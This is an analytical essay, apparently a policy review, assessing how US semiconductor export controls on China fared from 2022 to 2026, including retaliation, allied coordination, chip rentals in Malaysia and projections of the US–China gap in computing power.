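The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. Companies that take the money agree not to expand their chip operations in China, and in some cases not to upgrade them. On ChinaTalk, Chorzempa said the October controls could "supercharge" these conditions. A company now had little reason to turn down a subsidy in order to build an advanced plant in China, because the controls would deny the plant its equipment either way. Foreign firms that already had plants in China depended on waivers he called "potentially shaky".

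CSIS worried that the two policies would work against each other, with the law building up the industry while the controls took away its revenue. Chorzempa and CSIS could both be right, because he was talking about where companies build and CSIS was talking about what they can afford.

A foreign company can also avoid US rules by removing American parts and technology from its products, which is called designing out. Chorzempa and von Daniels thought the FDPR gave even companies outside China a reason to do this. Even if an American component is the best available, a product that contains it carries a legal risk that a competitor's product does not. Each time a company designs out an American part, Washington has less to control in future and learns less about China's strengths and weaknesses.

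O'Laughlin thought this would be slow and difficult. ASML had told investors that the rules would affect it less because it was a European company shipping European goods, but he pointed out that a San Diego firm makes one of its important subsystems.

The later studies hardly test this prediction. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese firms replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Those firms had no choice, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a German or Japanese company would redesign a product as a precaution. In its study of research spending, CSIS leaves open whether the controls cause American firms to lose market share in this way or whether China would have replaced them anyway.

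### Over-compliance

Chorzempa and von Daniels thought the complexity of the 139-page October rules was itself a burden on firms. Simple rules tend to restrict too much, but narrowly drafted ones are hard to follow, so some firms break them by accident and others leave a market to avoid the legal risk.

The New York Fed study shows firms pulling back in this way. After BIS blacklisted one of their customers, American suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted than comparable firms did, and formed at least 60 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would resell to blacklisted firms or be blacklisted themselves. That is certainly over-compliance, but the complicated drafting of the rules may have had little to do with it.

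Chorzempa and von Daniels cite a survey in which 45 per cent of American firms in China reported losing sales because customers feared that Washington would cut off their supplies. The US-China Business Council published this survey of its members in the summer of 2022, before the October rules, so the figure reflects earlier measures. It also does not show how much the firms lost.

One of those earlier measures put Xiaomi, a consumer electronics company, on a US list of Chinese military companies. The government backed down after a judge called the decision "arbitrary and capricious", but Chorzempa and von Daniels argue that by then almost any Chinese technology company had reason to think it could be next.

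### Chinese retaliation

In March 2023 Chorzempa and von Daniels found it striking that China had "not substantially retaliated" against the export controls. They attributed this partly to America's strong position in technology. They also thought Beijing wanted to contrast itself with Washington and avoid scaring off foreign investors. They added that China might instead punish Japan and the Netherlands, which are smaller, if they matched the American controls.

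The remark was out of date within two months. In May China announced that Micron had failed a cybersecurity review and banned its chips from certain infrastructure projects. In July it announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium, which are used in electronics. China produces 90 per cent of the world's gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium. It also blocked Intel's planned merger with the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor by letting the companies' deadline pass without a ruling, and in October it restricted exports of graphite, which is used in car batteries. Reva Goujon had anticipated the merger tactic on ChinaTalk, where she singled out China's competition regulator as a body with real power to disrupt deals.

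The companies China singled out were American, not Japanese or Dutch. Micron's revenue fell 49 per cent in its 2023 financial year. CSIS says China's ban on Micron probably contributed, but it can't have contributed much, because it came only about three months before that year ended and the memory market had already collapsed. The longer-term damage may be greater, since ITIF reports that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

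In 2024, *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, called Chinese retaliation "limited" because Beijing was approving export licences for the restricted minerals and welcoming a new Micron plant in Xi'an. That description no longer fit by December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again.

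## Whether the controls could slow Chinese AI

Chorzempa made no forecast about Chinese AI on ChinaTalk in October 2022. The panel also discussed whether China could catch up in chips, but that debate was between Jay Goldberg and Doug O'Laughlin. As Schneider records, Goldberg said that China had spent more than $100 billion in a decade and that SMIC was still as far behind TSMC as before. O'Laughlin replied that YMTC had kept pace with Western memory makers. He added that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had each lost a lot of money on subsidised chipmakers before closing the gap.

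Chorzempa's own answer, in the March 2023 paper, is conditional. It concerns export controls in general, so applying it to AI requires a further inference.

### When he thought export controls work

Chorzempa and von Daniels wrote that unilateral controls "will not be effective" at denying China dual-use technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, because China can buy it elsewhere. If Washington cannot persuade other suppliers to join, it can fall back on the FDPR, but that works only "in the few domains where the United States has a chokepoint", a step in the supply chain that buyers cannot easily replace. Even a chokepoint may not last. They argued that technology is "hard – if not impossible – to control forever", partly because foreign firms redesign their products to avoid American parts.

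They compared a coalition with gaps to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. American officials can make only a limited number of checks on where goods end up, and they need help from foreign authorities. Congress had a similar worry in 2018, when it urged officials to consider dropping controls that other countries did not match.

Chorzempa also points to a gap in American policy. In early 2023, American investors could still legally fund Chinese companies that were developing the products the United States refused to export. If those companies succeeded, the export controls would stop working.

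By these standards, the October 2022 rules were stronger on AI chips than on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and TSMC, which could make substitutes, depended on American tools. Controls on equipment needed a coalition because Japanese and Dutch firms also sold advanced machines.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions the view that China's dependence on foreign chip technology gives Washington and its allies a "potent weapon". The paper is a study of CoCom, the body through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Chorzempa and von Daniels also had doubts, because even under that much stronger regime, other countries kept finding ways to sell sensitive technology to the Soviet Union.

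### Huawei

When the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, it also issued a temporary licence that let some shipments continue, because telephone networks around the world relied on Huawei's equipment and a sudden cut-off would have angered foreign governments. Factories outside the United States kept supplying Huawei until the FDPR of August 2020. Chorzempa and von Daniels call that rule "a serious blow", but note that Huawei was still building much of Germany's 5G network in early 2023.

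Five months after their paper, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Wilse-Samson writes in *High Technology Competition* that SMIC used an older kind of lithography machine and reportedly got low yields, meaning many of the chips were unusable. TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips by then.

Huawei's recovery fits Chorzempa's view well. The FDPR hurt Huawei because it could not replace TSMC, and the damage eased once SMIC could do part of TSMC's job. But phone processors are easier to make than AI chips. AI chips are much larger, so each defect ruins more of the output, and a manufacturer with low yields struggles to make them in quantity. Goldberg had made a related point on ChinaTalk, distinguishing a laboratory that can produce one advanced wafer a day from a factory that produces 30,000 a month.

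### Russia

Unlike the China controls, the controls on Russia had a coalition behind them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 38 countries adopted similar restrictions, and the United States exempted its partners from the foreign direct product rule it applied to Russia. Russian imports collapsed at first. But Chorzempa and von Daniels wrote that such controls "can never be airtight", and the coalition did not bring down the Russian economy or end the war.

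Russia could still buy from China, which stayed outside the coalition, though O'Laughlin said on ChinaTalk that he had read of Russia importing Chinese chips with a defect rate of about 40 per cent. China has no comparable outside supplier for advanced AI chips, so a coalition could in principle do it more harm. But China has a large chip industry of its own, and European governments had much more trade to lose with China than with Russia. Chorzempa and von Daniels reported that EU policymakers saw Russia as an exceptional case and hesitated to treat China the same way.

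### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since late 2019, after a campaign by the Trump administration. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to tighten their export controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands extended its controls to some of ASML's older lithography machines.

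Japan and the Netherlands each restricted exports of listed machines, but neither matched the wider American controls on supplies and engineers for advanced Chinese chip plants. China could still buy unlisted machines from both countries, and Japan's equipment exports to China grew after its controls began.

In December 2024 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Chorzempa and von Daniels had recommended a similar bargain to the EU, with Europeans adopting controls strong enough for Washington to stop applying the rule to their trade. By the end of 2024, the allies had therefore met Chorzempa's condition on paper for some equipment.

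### How the American rules changed

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data-transfer rate that had allowed Nvidia to sell the A800. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy since then "inconsistent and mercurial".

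Some of the changes came out of trade negotiations. After restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, the administration agreed to license it again, along with AMD's MI308, in exchange for China loosening its controls on rare earth magnets, according to Fortune (2025). Those controls had given China leverage of its own. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, and Chatham House reports that his administration put a 25 per cent tariff on it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that "Beijing still has to let them in", according to The Vibes' *Trump approves limited Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2025).

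Washington also struggled with Chinese companies' use of subsidiaries and intermediaries. Chorzempa and von Daniels had predicted a "whack-a-mole game", since tens of thousands of Chinese firms have licences to supply the military and few are on American blacklists. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies, but suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

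Meanwhile, Chinese firms were getting Nvidia chips outside China. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported officials' fears that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, through overseas subsidiaries. Renting was even simpler, and it was legal. A Chinese developer could pay a data centre in another country to run its work on Nvidia chips without owning or importing them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August BIS was mapping these rentals.

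The United States held a chokepoint in AI chips, but for much of this period it either allowed sales to China or left a way around the controls.

### Chips, computing power and models

Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. China does much better on models than on the other two. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but rate China as their equal in AI models.

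*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even on these assumptions, Huawei's chips would supply only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls because, in this projection, Nvidia sells more chips each year and makes each one much more powerful.

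David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also says Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Market share is a poor measure of how much computing power China has. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. If the controls keep out most foreign chips, domestic firms can reach that share while the country as a whole remains short of computing power.

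Two recent estimates of the gap in models are much smaller. Both concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer delay in cybersecurity.

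Neither number measures the effect of the controls. Epoch compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese developers with American ones. Raschka identifies Kimi as the best Chinese model, but he puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind it. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, so export controls cannot explain why its model trails Kimi.

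Chinese developers have also had far more access to American chips than a strict ban would allow. They have rented them, bought weaker versions legally and, in some cases, used smuggled ones. The US Justice Department said one smuggling ring had tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model surprised the industry in early 2025, says it bought its processors before the controls applied. A small gap between Chinese and American models might mean that chips matter less than Washington thought, or that China got enough of them anyway. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets them catch up with less computing power.

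Benchmarks also don't measure how the controls affect the amount of AI China can run. A company needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it for customers. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that much of the benefit of successful controls is that China can run much less AI. A Chinese company could have an excellent model and still be unable to offer it to as many people, or run as many copies of it, as an American company can.

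### Buying time or speeding up a rival

The best argument that the controls work starts from this shortage of computing power. CFR expects the shortage to get worse because Chinese demand is growing faster than Huawei can expand. Chinese companies' behaviour supports this. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that they rushed to secure Nvidia capacity when they feared new limits on renting in November 2026. They would have had little reason to hurry if Huawei could supply what they needed.

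Chatham House doubts that this advantage is worth much. It accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that better algorithms are making computing power less important, citing DeepSeek's use of synthetic data and more efficient memory management. This weakens the case for chips as a permanent chokepoint but doesn't eliminate it, because American companies can adopt efficient methods too and run them on far more chips.

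A more serious objection is that the controls help create the industry that will make them useless. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that Chinese companies and research organisations began to invest in substitutes "at an unprecedented pace". Before the controls, some of them were content to buy American technology, whatever Beijing wanted. The controls gave them the same interest as their government in replacing it, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer easily choose Nvidia.

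The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) replies that Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance began before the chip controls. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because a government can want self-reliance for years before companies are willing to pay for it.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives a better reply by pointing out that Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars became world leaders without comparable export controls to push them. Tesla's presence in China also helped build the suppliers and train the staff that its Chinese competitors now use. Selling freely to China would therefore not necessarily have kept it dependent on American chips.

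Much of the disagreement is about when AI will make its largest advances. According to ICLE, controls are most valuable if those advances come soon, while China is short of chips. If the advances take ten years or more, China will probably have built its own advanced chip plants by then, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia revenue.

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. The other combines strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling with an end to H200 sales.

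| | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | US lead in 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030 than deals do, whether Chinese growth is slow or fast. But enforcement may itself speed up Chinese growth. If so, the slow column for deals should be compared with the fast column for enforcement, and the American lead is fivefold in both. Enforcement would then have given Washington a larger lead for a few years, but not by 2030. The value of those years depends on what happens once AI can build its own successors. Goujon and Reynolds treat this as the central dispute between the two camps, who disagree over whether such AI would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have only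 gradual effects.

### Rented chips in Malaysia

By late 2026 Malaysian data centres had become a key source of rented Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department moved against such rentals with a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. A week earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026).

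The rule is already law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. It has two main parts that affect renting:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, on the same scale as the 2022 chip threshold. About 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips would reach it.
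- Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* paraphrases an interview with Chorzempa published on 3 December. He said that the Commerce Department had closed a loophole that let Chinese firms rent chips in Malaysia as long as Chinese companies did not own them. He said this could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term because it removed an option for firms that rely on Nvidia. He also thought that the scrutiny of Nvidia had made both the White House and Congress more likely to tighten controls.

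"Closed" is a little too strong, because data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS could grant those licences, and smaller rentals remain below the limit. Enforcement is also uncertain. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS, whose comments EconoTimes reported alongside Chorzempa's, said the Commerce Department had lost technical expertise.

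His short-term prediction is still plausible, given how much Chinese developers relied on Malaysia. It is also consistent with Rhodium Group's estimate that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from six times China's computing power to 12 times, though that estimate also assumes an end to smuggling and H200 sales. Chorzempa left open how much the change would help China develop its own chip industry. Rhodium Group projects that, under strict enforcement, the United States could have 17 times China's computing power in 2030 or only five times, depending on how far that industry develops.
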